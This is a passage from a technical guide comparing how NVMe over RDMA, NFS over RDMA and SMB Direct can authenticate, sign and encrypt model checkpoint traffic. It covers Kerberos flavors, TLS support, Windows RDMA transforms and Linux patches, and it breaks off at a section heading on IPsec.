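Failed TLS handshakes can also be easy to miss. Linux used to log them only as debugging messages, which most systems do not keep. A 2025 patch, *nvme-tcp: log TLS handshake failures at error level*, made Linux log them as errors.

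### The gap on RDMA

DeSanti gives two reasons why NVMe over RDMA cannot use TLS. NVM Express has not specified how to combine them, and network cards do not implement TLS in the hardware that handles RDMA data. A specification alone would not help much, because only the card handles the data before it reaches its final buffer.

TLS protects an ordered stream of bytes, which TCP provides. InfiniBand and RoCEv2 do not use TCP, so they have no such stream for TLS to protect. iWARP does run over TCP, but its cards place data directly in memory, so they would need to handle TLS in the same hardware.

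Revision 1.0c of the RDMA Transport Specification, which NVM Express published in December 2023, has no section on security, and its section on key management covers memory keys, not encryption keys. A discovery entry for TCP has a security-type field with values for no security, TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3. A discovery entry for RDMA gives the queue pair type, RDMA network type and connection method, but has no security field. It may also include an InfiniBand partition key, which identifies a group of machines and is not an encryption key.

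NVM Express has revised the RDMA specification three times since then:

| Revision | Date | Evidence about a secure channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | August 2024 | The official list of changes has one entry, a clarification about lost connections |
| 1.2 | August 2025 | The announcement highlights recovery from path failures, power limits, device configuration and sustainability |
| 1.3 | August 2026 | Press reports mention post-quantum cryptography, but no TLS for RDMA |

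The evidence for revision 1.1 is strong because it comes from a full list of changes. For revision 1.2, the only evidence is NVM Express's announcement, which covers all 11 NVMe specifications and names just the main features.

The trade outlet CBINEWS (2026) lists revision 1.3 among the specifications released with NVMe 2.4. According to Techstrong IT's *NVM Express Updates NVMe Standards for AI Virtualization and Security*, that release adds encryption algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. New algorithms alone do not give RDMA a secure channel. If the release had added one, it would probably have been announced prominently with the other security features. Still, anyone considering a product that is advertised as supporting TLS for NVMe over RDMA should ask which section of the specification it implements.

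### Choosing between RDMA and TLS

Without help from another layer, the choice for a checkpoint store looks like this:

| | NVMe over RDMA | NVMe over TCP with TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | DH-HMAC-CHAP, if both ends support it | PSK, in every TLS handshake |
| Someone copies the traffic | Can read the checkpoint | Sees encrypted data |
| Someone alters the traffic | NVMe does not detect it | TLS detects it and ends the connection |
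| Direct data placement by RDMA | Yes | No |

NVMe over RDMA is hard to justify on a network where an attacker might control a switch or another machine, unless something else encrypts the traffic. IPsec can do this beneath NVMe on some RDMA networks. An operator might reasonably accept the risk on a small, isolated network between file servers and their storage arrays, but then only the isolation protects the traffic, and that protection ends if someone connects another machine.

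How much TLS slows transfers depends on the hardware, but the load on each machine is a useful starting point. The production run in Lockwood's data sent its checkpoints at about 52 GB/s. If 64 hosts shared that load evenly, each would encrypt 0.8 GB/s. The 8 subsystems would each decrypt 6.5 GB/s, so the storage side is likely to reach its limit first. A test should measure both saving and loading, since a restart may make every host read at once.

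An operator can also split the traffic, sending checkpoints over TCP with TLS and less sensitive data over RDMA. The checkpoint volumes must then be unavailable through the RDMA ports, because a host could otherwise reach them over RDMA, where the TLS requirement doesn't apply.

### Which products support it

Support for NVMe/TCP with TLS is recent and uneven. Red Hat offers it as a technology preview, which customers can try but Red Hat does not fully support in production. *NVMe/TCP Transport Layer Security (TLS)*, a Red Hat development ticket for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, lists full support for all the TLS features as the goal, and there is a matching ticket for version 9. Oracle includes TLS for NVMe/TCP in UEK8, its own kernel for Oracle Linux. NetApp added it in version 9.16.1 of ONTAP, the operating system of its storage arrays.

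The host and the storage system must support the same way of obtaining the PSK. A product may accept configured PSKs but be unable to generate them through DH-HMAC-CHAP. Linux gained host support for generating them this way in a separate set of patches from Reinecke. Both products should also follow TP 8018, because it changes how they derive the key.

Conformance to the NVMe/TCP specification doesn't establish that a product supports TLS, because TLS is optional. The University of New Hampshire InterOperability Laboratory tests NVMe products, and its *Test Plan for NVMe TCP Transport Conformance* (2026) is based on revision 1.2 of that specification. A buyer still needs to test the exact host and array versions together, and to check that the array refuses a connection without TLS.

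## Choosing a security flavor for NFS over RDMA

Every NFS request has a security flavor, which determines how the server identifies the user and whether anything protects the request in transit. The simplest flavor, sys, sends a user number that the server cannot verify. The other three use Kerberos to prove the user's identity. Of these, krb5 does only that, krb5i also detects changes to the data, and krb5p also encrypts it. NFS can therefore encrypt a checkpoint over RDMA without relying on another layer, which NVMe cannot do. However, krb5i and krb5p cannot use direct data placement.

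### How NFS splits a request

NFS uses remote procedure call (RPC), in which a client sends a call to a server and receives a reply. RFC 8166, by Lever and colleagues, specifies how to carry these messages over RDMA.

Most NFS calls are small. In version 3, a request for a file's attributes is 56 bytes and the reply is about 100. Every implementation must accept messages of at least 1,024 bytes, so both fit in an ordinary RDMA message with a short header in front.

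A checkpoint write is far too large to send inline, so the client takes the data out of the call but leaves the byte count. In the RDMA header, it lists the memory key, the buffer's address and length, and the data's original position in the call. It sends the header and the shortened call in one message, and the server then fetches the data with an RDMA read, as in an NVMe save.

RFC 8166 calls the separate piece of data a chunk. The exact amount of data a read will return isn't known in advance, so the client provides a buffer big enough for the maximum, and the server includes the actual length in its reply.

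The user's identity stays in the call and the file data travels separately, so a server can verify the identity without verifying the data.

### With sys, the server believes the client

A call that uses the sys flavor contains a user ID, a primary group ID and up to 16 more group IDs, which the server compares with the file's permissions. The call also names the client machine, but the name can be false, and servers typically ignore it. *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default* (Myklebust and Lever, RFC 9289) concludes that sys by itself offers "little to no communication security."

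Suppose user 1001 owns a checkpoint directory that nobody else may read. The operating system on each training machine normally keeps other users out by putting the logged-in user's number in each request. But an administrator of any machine that is allowed to use the directory can send requests as user 1001, and the server cannot distinguish them from that user's own requests. An attacker who compromises one training machine may therefore be able to copy or replace every team's checkpoints.

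An ordinary user could do the same by sending NFS requests that bypass the operating system's NFS client. Servers traditionally prevent this by accepting requests only from low-numbered ports, which Unix systems reserve for administrators. The original definition of sys, which RFC 9289 quotes, relies on these ports but warns that not all systems enforce the restriction. The check was designed for TCP and UDP, and RDMA can give ordinary programs direct access to the network card, so the check may not work over RDMA.

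### What export rules and root squashing add

An export is a directory that an NFS server makes available, usually only to listed IP addresses. An attacker on the same network may be able to get around this restriction by taking over the address of an allowed machine that is switched off.

The rules also don't restrict which user IDs an allowed machine sends. They can still limit the damage from a compromised machine if each team has its own machines and export, because that machine can then reach only one team's checkpoints. This doesn't work when the scheduler can run any team's job on any machine, since every machine then needs access to every export.

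On Unix systems, the administrator account, root, is user 0. A server with root squashing treats requests from user 0 as coming from an anonymous user with few rights. This stops root on a training machine from opening every file just by being root. Root can still send requests as another user, such as user 1001, because root squashing applies only to user 0.

Training software in containers often runs as root, so root squashing can prevent it from saving checkpoints. Turning off root squashing lets it save them but gives root on every allowed machine full control of the export. Running the jobs under an ordinary user ID is much safer.

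### What krb5 proves

Kerberos is a login system in which a central server shares a secret with each user and each service. A logged-in user can get a ticket for the NFS server. The ticket contains a new session key, encrypted so that only the NFS server can read it. The client and the NFS server then prove to each other that they have the session key, so a machine can't impersonate the server without the server's secret.

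With krb5, the client uses the session key to add a checksum of the header to every call. The header includes a transaction number, the type of call and a sequence number. The server can therefore verify the user and reject a replayed call.

The checksum doesn't cover the rest of the call, which specifies the file, the position in it and the data. An attacker who can alter traffic could replace the weights or direct the write to another file without changing the header. So krb5 is a good defense against other users of the cluster, but it does not protect the checkpoint in transit.

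krb5 also reduces RDMA performance only slightly. According to Lever and colleagues, it does not change which data can travel as chunks. It makes the headers larger, so some calls that would otherwise fit in a single message need an extra RDMA transfer.

With krb5, an administrator of a training machine can still steal the tickets of users logged in there, but can act only as users whose tickets or keys are on the machine, rather than as any user, as sys would allow. This advantage disappears if every training job runs under the same shared account.

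Tickets often expire within a day, while a training run can last for weeks. The job needs a way to get new ones, usually the account's long-term key stored in a file on the machine. Anyone who copies this file can obtain tickets as that user until an administrator changes the key, so the file needs as much protection as the checkpoint.

Myklebust and Lever give two reasons why many sites still use sys. Administrators have to provide keys for every client, including temporary ones, which is a lot of work when there are many clients. Kerberos also usually requires one organization to manage both machine and user identities, but a cloud provider might want to manage the machines and let customers manage their own users.

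NFS over RDMA has its own port, 20049, but some clients set up Kerberos on a separate TCP connection to the standard NFS port, 2049. RFC 8166 therefore requires a server that offers Kerberos over RDMA to also offer NFS over TCP. A firewall that blocks port 2049 can stop Kerberos from working for those clients. If the port is open, the checkpoint export needs the same restrictions over TCP as over RDMA, or an attacker could reach the files through whichever transport is less protected.

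### Why krb5i and krb5p give up direct data placement

With krb5i, the checksum also covers the contents of the call and the reply. With krb5p, the sender encrypts these contents. RFC 8166 forbids the sender to move file data as a separate chunk with either flavor, so saving a checkpoint takes a longer route:

1. The client builds the complete call, with the file data inside it.
2. Its processor calculates the checksum or encrypts the contents, using a temporary buffer.
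3. The client registers the temporary buffer and sends the server a short RDMA header that says where to find the call.
4. The server fetches the whole call by RDMA read into a temporary buffer of its own.
5. The server's processor checks or decrypts the contents.
6. The server extracts the file data, carries out the write and replies.

RDMA still moves the data between the machines, but the data no longer goes straight to its final buffer, and the processors at both ends have to handle every byte.

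During a restore, the client registers a buffer large enough for the whole reply, and the server writes the protected reply into it. The client's processor then checks or decrypts the reply before the training software can use the weights. Lever and colleagues recommend closing the buffer to remote access before the check. Otherwise, someone with the memory key could change the weights after they passed the check.

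The immediate reason for the rule is padding. RPC pads each item to a multiple of four bytes, so an item of 1,001 bytes gets 3 more. If the item travels as a chunk, the padding does not cross the network. Padding bytes are often zeros but don't have to be, so the receiver cannot reliably rebuild the exact message that the sender protected, and the checksum or decryption could fail. The rule applies even to a checkpoint write that needs no padding because its length is already a multiple of four.

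A new version of the protocol could fix the padding, but it would still need the temporary buffers unless the network card did the cryptography. Myklebust and Lever report that no hardware for Kerberos encryption has reached the market, and they consider such hardware impractical for large systems because each user's messages have a different key.

The Linux NFS client follows the rule. Chuck Lever, an Oracle engineer and co-author of both RFCs, added this behavior in *xprtrdma: No direct data placement with krb5i and krb5p*. On Lever's InfiniBand test machines, moving whole messages added only about 5 microseconds in each direction for small requests. That figure is a poor guide to the overhead for a checkpoint of several terabytes, most of which is likely to come from cryptography and copying. Lever also pointed out that direct placement would not help much with krb5i or krb5p, since the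 processor has to touch every byte anyway.

Losing direct placement should also rule out the direct path between storage and GPU memory, because the data has to pass through the processor first.

Even with krb5p, an eavesdropper can read the RDMA header and parts of the RPC header, including transaction numbers and the location and size of registered buffers. The RDMA headers also have no integrity protection, so an attacker could change them to break the connection or redirect data to a different registered buffer on the client. Lever and colleagues note that krb5i and krb5p let the client detect unexpected content in a reply, but they cannot prevent the disruption.

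### Who can impersonate whom

| Attacker | sys | krb5 | krb5i | krb5p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user on an allowed machine | Any user, if the attacker can bypass the normal NFS client | Nobody, without a stolen ticket or key | Same as krb5 | Same as krb5 |
| Administrator of an allowed machine | Any user, except root if the server squashes it | Users with tickets or keys on that machine | Same as krb5 | Same as krb5 |
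| Machine posing as the server | Succeeds | Fails without the server's secret | Same as krb5 | Same as krb5 |
| Someone who can read and alter traffic | Any user | Nobody, but can read the data and change a real user's request | Nobody, but can read the data | Nobody, and cannot read the data |

The table assumes the export accepts only one flavor. A server can allow several, in which case the client asks for the list and chooses one. If an export allows both krb5p and sys, an attacker can choose sys, so adding krb5p gives no protection against impersonation until the administrator removes sys. The client's settings should also name the required flavor, because otherwise a machine posing as the server could offer only sys.

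### TLS for NFS stops at TCP and UDP

RFC 9289 adds TLS to RPC, and therefore to NFS. Over TCP, the client sends an empty call to check whether the server supports TLS. If the server replies with STARTTLS, the two begin a TLS 1.3 handshake on the same connection.

The NVMe designers moved TLS to a second connection because commands that arrived between these two stages caused trouble. RFC 9289 keeps one connection but requires the receiver to discard anything that arrives between the stages. An attacker in the path can still change the server's unencrypted answer so that TLS appears to be unavailable. A client can defend against this by refusing to continue without TLS.

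The server proves its identity with a certificate or, optionally, a pre-shared key. The client may do the same or remain anonymous. TLS with an anonymous client protects the traffic, but the server can't verify which machine sent the user IDs in a sys request.

If both machines prove their identity, the server can decide which user numbers to accept from each machine. An administrator of a training machine can still send any user number the server accepts from that machine, because TLS identifies the machine and not the user. Combining TLS with krb5 solves this. Myklebust and Lever recommend turning off the extra protections of krb5i and krb5p in that case, since TLS already provides them.

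Myklebust and Lever restrict the mechanism to TCP and UDP, so it doesn't cover RDMA. They say that RPC over RDMA can use security beneath the RDMA layer, but they don't specify how, and they leave the exchange of certificates to a future version of the protocol. RFC 8166 also favors protection at a lower layer where performance matters, such as IPsec in the network card, which could preserve most of RDMA's efficiency.

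### The mount that asked for both RDMA and TLS

A client mounts an export to make it appear as a local directory. In 2023, Linux developers were testing a new mount option, xprtsec, that turns on TLS. On May 30, Kornievskaia (2023) reported in *what should happen for proto=rdma,xprtsec=tls* mounting an export with the options for both RDMA and TLS. The mount succeeded and Linux listed TLS among the mount's settings, but the connection was not encrypted.

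An administrator who checked the settings would have believed that TLS was protecting the checkpoints. Lever replied that the mount should have failed, and had expected it to fail because the RDMA code lacked the functions that indicate TLS support. Kornievskaia suggested a check that would reject TLS with RDMA, then found the same fault with UDP.

Lever was already rewriting this part of the code after a review by Trond Myklebust, who maintains the Linux NFS client. On June 2, Kornievskaia tested the new version and confirmed that Linux now refused TLS with either RDMA or UDP. An administrator could not tell from the error message that RDMA was the problem, because it reported only an incorrect mount option.

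Linux adopted the fix, though not in the form Kornievskaia first proposed. Lever's *NFS: Add an "xprtsec=" NFS mount option*, the patch that introduced the option, already rejects TLS on anything except TCP. Myklebust submitted that patch on July 1 in *Please pull NFS client updates for Linux 6.5* (2023), and Torvalds accepted it the same day in *Merge tag 'nfs-for-6.5-1'* (2023). The faulty version existed only in code under review and never reached an official Linux release.

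Linux distributions and storage vendors sometimes ship their own versions of the NFS client, so the combination of TLS and RDMA is still worth testing. Even if a client accepts both options, the TLS setting it displays may have no effect.

On TCP, the Linux option is stricter than the "permitted" setting for NVMe. It has three values:

| Value | What Linux does |
|---|---|
| none | Does not use TLS; this is the default |
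| tls | Encrypts the connection, but the client does not prove its identity |
| mtls | Encrypts the connection, and both machines prove their identity |

With tls or mtls, the mount fails if the first handshake fails. If TLS is unavailable when the client reconnects, Linux drops the connection and retries instead of continuing without encryption. Lever mentioned plans for an automatic setting, but administrators would need to check that it doesn't silently fall back to an unencrypted connection before relying on it.

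### Two drafts that would have gone further

The NFS developers have published drafts on two related problems, but neither has given RDMA a secure channel.

Lever (2021), *Pseudo-flavors for Remote Procedure Calls with Transport Layer Security*, defined new labels that a server could have used alongside sys to tell clients which protection an export required. One label meant that the client and server had to prove their identities to each other, another that they had to encrypt the connection, and a third that they had to do both. A server would have rejected sys requests that arrived without the required protection.

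The draft alone would not have encrypted RDMA traffic. It stated that RPC over RDMA had no security service of its own, although a server might recognize protection at a lower layer, such as IPsec. Lever knew of no software that implemented the new labels, and the draft has expired.

The second draft, *RPC-over-RDMA Version 2 Protocol* (Lever and Noveck, 2022), describes a successor to the current protocol. RFC 9289 leaves the exchange of certificates over RDMA to a future version, but this draft was last revised in June 2022 and has expired. Anyone planning a checkpoint store should therefore work with the current version and not count on a built-in secure channel arriving soon.

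### Which combination to choose

| Setup | Proves the user | Detects changes in transit | Hides the checkpoint | Direct data placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sys over RDMA | No | No | No | Yes |
| krb5 over RDMA | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| krb5i over RDMA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| krb5p over RDMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| krb5 over RDMA, with IPsec beneath it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the network card handles IPsec |
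| krb5 over TCP, with TLS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Choosing sys is reasonable only if every machine that can reach the export is equally trusted and the storage network is isolated. A shared cluster should use at least krb5, because otherwise a single compromised machine exposes every team's checkpoints.

If attackers might read or alter the traffic, krb5p is the simplest solution that keeps RDMA, but it is not necessarily the fastest. TLS uses one set of keys per connection, whereas krb5p needs different keys for different users, so TLS encryption is easier to offload to a network card. TCP with TLS could therefore be faster than krb5p over RDMA, despite giving up RDMA. An operator should test both on their own machines before deciding.

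krb5i is a poor compromise for confidential weights because it prevents direct data placement but still lets an eavesdropper copy the model. It makes more sense for data that is public but must not change, such as a published model.

### What Linux and other products support

The Linux client supports these combinations:

| Protection | Over RDMA | Over TCP |
|---|---|---|
| sys | Yes | Yes |
| krb5 | Yes, with direct data placement | Yes |
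| krb5i and krb5p | Yes, by moving whole messages | Yes |
| TLS | No, Linux refuses the mount | Yes, since Linux 6.5 |

The TLS code that Lever added in *SUNRPC: Add a TCP-with-TLS RPC transport class* works only with TCP. Henry's March 2026 patch, *NFS: map TCP_TLS to TCP for mountd transport*, shows that the TLS option still switches the connection to TCP with TLS. It fixes a fault that could crash the Linux kernel when a client used TLS with NFS version 3. Anyone moving checkpoints to TCP with TLS can avoid the crash by using a kernel with the fix or NFS version 4.

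The Linux server has a matching export option that lets an administrator require TLS for a particular export. Dickson's *Update to support for the NFS RPC-with-TLS (RHEL-14754)* brought it to CentOS Stream, the development version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. A client on RDMA cannot meet the TLS requirement, so the server should refuse it, which a quick test can confirm. The option is useful for a site that has moved its checkpoints to TCP and wants to prevent access to them over unencrypted RDMA.

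A commercial storage system might not support the same security flavors over RDMA as Linux does. NetApp, Everpure and VAST all offer NFS over RDMA, but a product that supports Kerberos over TCP and sys over RDMA might not support Kerberos over RDMA. A buyer should ask the vendor which flavors work over RDMA for each version of NFS, and whether the server can refuse sys on a particular export.

A test should also check which transport the connection uses after mounting with krb5p. If the product doesn't support that flavor over RDMA, the client may have connected over TCP. The checkpoint would still be encrypted, but the performance measurements would be for TCP rather than RDMA.

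## Signing and encrypting SMB Direct

SMB is the Windows file-sharing protocol, and SMB Direct carries it over RDMA. It is rare in AI clusters but matters wherever people keep or copy checkpoints on Windows file servers. The server verifies the user when a session starts, and both machines can then sign or encrypt everything that follows. Before Windows Server 2022, signing or encrypting disabled direct data placement. Newer versions can keep it enabled while encrypting, and very probably while signing, but only if both machines support the new method.

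### How a session moves from TCP to RDMA

A Windows client doesn't open its first connection over RDMA. Microsoft's *Appendix A: Product Behavior*, which lists how each version of Windows implements SMB, describes a switch from TCP:

1. The client connects over TCP, and the two machines agree on a version of SMB and on options such as the encryption algorithm.
2. The user logs in, through Kerberos or an older protocol called NTLM. Both machines derive the session's keys from the login.
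3. The client asks the server for a list of its network interfaces. This is part of a feature called SMB Multichannel.
4. If both machines have RDMA-capable cards, the client picks the fastest pairs of addresses and opens two RDMA connections for each pair.
5. The RDMA connections join the existing session. The client stops using the TCP connection but keeps it open in case RDMA fails.

The RDMA connections use IP addresses, so an InfiniBand network must also carry IP, as Metzmacher (2026), in *New Transports in Samba*, points out.

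Because SMB can fall back to TCP, a checkpoint can save successfully without using RDMA. Windows Server opens the extra connections needed for RDMA when more than one request is waiting, and desktop Windows does so when more than eight are waiting, so a light test may use only TCP. Turning off SMB Multichannel also turns off SMB Direct.

### What the login proves

Unlike an NFS server that accepts sys, an SMB server verifies the user at login and ties the session to that user. As with krb5, an administrator of a training machine can act only as users whose sessions or credentials are on that machine.

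Containers can weaken this. Microsoft's *SMB features in Windows and Windows Server* describes global mapping, which containers need to reach a remote share. Every user and application on the machine can then use the share, so they all connect to the server under one identity. If several teams run containers on the same machine, each team's checkpoints need some other protection from the other teams.

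SMB 3.1.1, the current version, also protects the negotiation. Both machines hash the negotiation and login messages and use the result to derive the session's keys. If an attacker removes encryption from the list of options, the two machines derive different keys and the connection fails. DH-HMAC-CHAP has no such protection for its lists of hash functions and Diffie-Hellman groups. Windows servers also sign their final login message, except when the user is a guest or anonymous, so the client can check that the server has the session key.

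Microsoft recommends Kerberos over NTLM and advises against connecting to shares by IP address. Windows Server 2025 lets an administrator block NTLM on outgoing connections.

Signing and encryption after login are optional, according to Microsoft's *Versioning and Capability Negotiation*. Without either, later requests contain no cryptographic proof of who sent them, so an attacker who can inject packets into the connection could send requests as the logged-in user. NFS with krb5 is stronger in this respect because each call has a checksum that covers at least its header.

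### Signing and encryption

With signing, the sender uses a session key to calculate a signature over the whole message and puts it in the header. As with krb5i, the receiver can detect changes in transit, but an eavesdropper can still read the data. Windows signs a session if either machine requires it.

The encryption algorithm hides the message and produces a similar check value, which the sender adds to the message. Encryption therefore also detects changes, and Microsoft's *Reduced networking performance after you enable SMB Encryption or SMB Signing* confirms that Windows doesn't separately sign a session that requires encryption.

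The default encryption algorithm is AES-128-GCM. Windows Server 2022 added versions with 256-bit keys, mainly to meet government requirements. Microsoft keeps the 128-bit default for speed and knows of no practical attack on it, so the operator of a checkpoint store has little reason to change it unless a regulation requires the longer key.

### Why security used to disable direct placement

Before Windows Server 2022, SMB could protect only what was inside its messages. Direct placement moves file data outside those messages, so the data would have crossed the network unsigned and unencrypted. To avoid this, when an administrator turned on signing or encryption, Windows stopped using RDMA reads and writes and sent the data inside the messages instead.

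The messages still traveled over RDMA, but in pieces of at most 1,394 bytes, according to Microsoft. At that limit, the 980 GB checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 700 million pieces. Software on one machine had to cut up the data, and software on the other had to reassemble it. *SMB3 Landscape Directions* (George and Xin, 2018), a talk by Microsoft engineers, rated this method as slower than ordinary TCP assisted by the network card.

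In its support article, Microsoft recommends leaving signing and encryption off where network performance is important, for example in Storage Spaces Direct, which combines the drives of several Windows servers. The messages that Windows logs limit this advice to trustworthy private networks with strict access control. For highly secure sites on Server 2016 or 2019, Microsoft recommends keeping both protections and not using RDMA.

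Some administrators may have turned on signing without expecting the slowdown. Microsoft notes that it can appear after someone applies the company's recommended security settings for Server 2016.

### How Windows encrypts RDMA data

George and Xin asked whether SMB could keep direct placement by protecting the file data separately from the message. Microsoft does this with the RDMA transform, a small structure in the request or response that describes how the sender protected the data. The two types of transform are encryption and signing, and the client and server agree during negotiation on which they can use.

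Microsoft's *Application Requests Writing to a File or Named Pipe* and Microsoft's *Receiving an SMB2 WRITE Request* together describe an encrypted save:

1. The client encrypts the file data with the session's key and a nonce, a value it must not reuse. This also produces a check value of up to 16 bytes.
2. The client registers the buffer of encrypted data with its network card.
3. It sends an encrypted write request, which contains the nonce, the check value, and the buffer's address, length and memory key.
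4. The server fetches the encrypted data with an RDMA read and places it in a new buffer.
5. The server decrypts the data and checks it. If the check fails, the server rejects the write.
6. The server writes the data to storage and replies.

With the signing transform, the client leaves the data unencrypted and sends a signature, which the server checks after the RDMA read. During a restore, the server encrypts or signs the data, as Microsoft's *Receiving an SMB2 READ Request* specifies, and the client checks it on arrival.

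The processors do all the cryptography, so this method works with ordinary RDMA cards. However, the card no longer delivers data that is ready to use, because a processor still has to decrypt every byte. The method improves on the old one by sending data across the network in large RDMA transfers instead of hundreds of millions of small messages.

Xin (2020), in *Securing SMB3 over RDMA*, listed RDMA encryption as shipped in a 2020 Windows release and RDMA signing as feature complete. However, Microsoft's appendix excludes Windows 10 and every server version before Server 2022. Server 2022 and Windows 11 are therefore the minimum versions to plan for in a checkpoint store. On the desktop, Microsoft limits the feature to the Enterprise, Education and Pro for Workstations editions.

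### Does a signed session keep direct placement?

This question became more important when Windows Server 2025 began requiring signing by default, because many sessions are now signed but not encrypted. Microsoft's documents conflict on the answer.

Under the instructions for writing a file, the client must put the data inside the message whenever the session requires signing or encryption. The same page then explains how to sign or encrypt data for an RDMA transfer, but a client following the first rule would never reach that step. Microsoft's *Application Requests Reading from a File or Named Pipe* also allows RDMA only when the session requires neither signing nor encryption.

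Taken literally, these rules would also prevent direct placement with encryption, but Microsoft advertises that combination. The rules probably predate the transforms.

The rest of the evidence favors signing with direct placement. Microsoft's appendix lists both transforms for Windows 11, Server 2022 and later versions. The server instructions explain how to verify a signature on data fetched by RDMA, and how to sign data for a restore when the session is signed but not encrypted. *SMB3 Landscape and Directions* (Tran and Xin, 2021) also charts RDMA performance for signed transfers on Server 2022 separately from signed transfers on an older version.

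A signed session between two machines running Server 2022, Windows 11 or later very probably keeps direct placement. The main reason for doubt is that Microsoft's support article announcing SMB Direct encryption in Server 2022 doesn't mention signing. A site that depends on signing alone should confirm this by measuring a large transfer.

If only one machine supports the signing transform, a signed session falls back to small messages. For example, a Server 2025 client requires signing when it connects to a Server 2019 file server, which has no transforms. Upgrading only the client can therefore slow down every checkpoint, even if nobody changes a setting on the file server.

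### What Windows Server 2025 requires by default

In *Next generation SMB in Windows Server 2025 & Windows*, Pyle (2024) ranked security first and performance second among Microsoft's priorities for the release. Microsoft consistently describes Server 2025 as requiring signing on outbound connections, those it opens to other machines.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent on whether Windows Server 2025 requires signing for inbound connections by default. The page on security hardening says it does, while the feature list mentions only outbound connections. The appendix says that Windows servers require signing by default only if they are domain controllers, the machines that manage logins. An earlier Microsoft announcement also excluded inbound connections to test versions of Windows Server from the new default. A Server 2025 file server may therefore accept an unsigned session from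 a Linux machine or an older Windows client. Administrators can prevent this by explicitly requiring signing.

One line in the same feature list describes encryption as required by default for outbound connections, but then says that administrators *can* mandate it. Microsoft's *SMB security enhancements* also treats encryption as something to turn on, so it would be risky to assume that the default settings encrypt anything.

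Some vendors suggest turning off signing, the new default. Tuxera, which sells the SMB server Fusion SMB, tells customers with Windows 11 or Server 2025 clients to do this for maximum performance. The advice is not specific to RDMA, and disabling signing is a poor choice for checkpoints unless encryption replaces it.

### Linux and Samba

The Linux kernel includes an SMB client called cifs and an SMB server called ksmbd. Samba is a separate server that runs outside the kernel. Their support for SMB Direct is newer and less complete than Microsoft's.

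In November 2022, the developer David Howells observed that the Linux client encrypted SMB messages but sent the file data over RDMA unencrypted. He wondered whether ksmbd was at fault and thought the network card would have to do the encryption. Metzmacher (2022) replied that it was a client bug and that the encryption belonged above the RDMA layer. An administrator who had turned on encryption could have sent entire checkpoints in readable form.

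Metzmacher's *cifs: don't try to use rdma offload on encrypted connections* fixed this by making the client put the data back inside encrypted messages. That protects the checkpoint but gives up direct placement, because the client did not yet support Microsoft's transforms. Hellwig (2023) agreed that confidential data should not cross the network unencrypted and said RDMA transfers could be restored by encrypting on the network card or by encrypting into a temporary buffer first.

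Metzmacher also observed that Windows servers and ksmbd of the time seemed to accept the unencrypted data. This is consistent with Microsoft's server instructions, which tell the server to reject an unencrypted request that announces encrypted RDMA data but have no rule against an encrypted request that points to unencrypted data. Requiring encryption on the server is therefore not enough if the client has this fault.

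The first patches for SMB Direct in the Linux client, from Li (2017), included one that disabled signing over RDMA. In 2023, the client supported neither the signing transform nor the encryption transform, and Metzmacher's 2026 talk doesn't mention either.

Namjae Jeon added the encryption transform to the server, ksmbd, on August 16, 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/fs/smb/common/*. Another change by Jeon that day lets an administrator require encryption on a single share and makes ksmbd reject unencrypted requests to it. The description of the first change mentions encryption but not signing, so a Windows client that signs without encrypting may still lose direct placement with ksmbd. Both changes are recent enough that many installed kernels won't have them.

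Samba's support for SMB Direct was almost finished in April 2026, and Metzmacher expected most of it to be ready for the September release. It depends on a kernel interface that was still a prototype then. In Metzmacher's tests, one client read about 46 GB/s from Samba over two 200-gigabit links, the same as from Windows. The benchmark slides don't show whether signing or encryption was on, so this speed may not apply to a protected session.

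| Software | Encrypted data by RDMA read and write | Signed data by RDMA read and write |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2019 and earlier | No | No |
| Windows Server 2022 and later | Yes | Very probably |
| Linux client (cifs) | Not in 2023 | Not in 2023 |
| Linux server (ksmbd) | In code from August 2026 | No evidence of it |
| Samba | Unclear; SMB Direct itself is new | Unclear |

### Settings for a checkpoint share

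Encryption is the best setting for confidential checkpoints if both machines support the encryption transform. It covers everything signing does and doesn't depend on support for signed RDMA transfers, which is less certain.

An administrator can require encryption for one share or for the whole server. By default, Windows then refuses clients that can't encrypt. The RejectUnencryptedAccess setting controls this and should stay on. Microsoft also recommends removing SMB 1.0, because it has no encryption and the protected negotiation can't prevent a downgrade to it.

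The client should require encryption too. Otherwise, a misconfigured server might leave the connection unencrypted. Windows administrators can set this requirement for a single mapped drive or through a central policy, and Windows Server 2025 can apply it to all outbound connections.

When Windows file servers in a failover cluster share storage, they also send file data to each other. Encrypting the checkpoint share protects data between the training machine and the first server, but not necessarily the traffic between servers. Windows Server 2022 and later have a separate setting for that traffic, which should match the share's setting.

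If one machine doesn't support the transforms, the safest option is to keep encryption on and use TCP. George and Xin's comparison suggests this is also faster than sending small messages over RDMA. Leaving both signing and encryption off preserves RDMA's speed, but then only network isolation protects the checkpoint.

Audits should read the signing requirement from the SMB configuration, not the Windows registry. Since the default changed, Windows can require signing even when the registry has no entry for it, so a tool that checks only the registry may report the requirement incorrectly.

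### Counters that reveal a fallback

Windows has two performance counters for direct placement, Bytes RDMA Read/sec and Bytes RDMA Written/sec, under SMB Direct Connection. To use them, an administrator copies a large file in each direction and watches both counters. The file should be larger than the machine's memory so that cached data doesn't distort the result. Small files don't work for this test because Windows sends transfers of up to 4 KB inside the message anyway.

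If both counters stay near zero during the copy, SMB is not using direct placement. It may have fallen back to small messages, or the session may be on TCP. Repeating the copy with signing and encryption off, using a file that isn't confidential, helps separate the causes. If the counters rise only in the repeat copy, the security settings triggered the fallback.

The Windows client also logs event 30909 when it uses SMB Direct with signing and event 30910 when it uses it with encryption. On Server 2019 and earlier, either event suggests a fallback. On newer versions, the counters are better evidence because the event descriptions indicate only that signing or encryption is in use.

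High counters show that data is moving by RDMA, but not that it is encrypted. Between two Windows servers from 2022 or later, high counters are expected with encryption on. With a Linux client that lacks the encryption transform, they suggest that the client is sending the checkpoint unencrypted.

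## Encrypting beneath the storage protocol

If a storage protocol has no secure channel over RDMA, an operator may be able to encrypt the network packets that carry it. IPsec does this for RoCEv2 and iWARP, and recent network cards can run it while keeping direct data placement. MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic, usually one link at a time, so the switches can still read the data. Native InfiniBand can use neither, and its partition keys separate groups of machines but don't encrypt their traffic.

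### Why the IETF chose IPsec for RDMA

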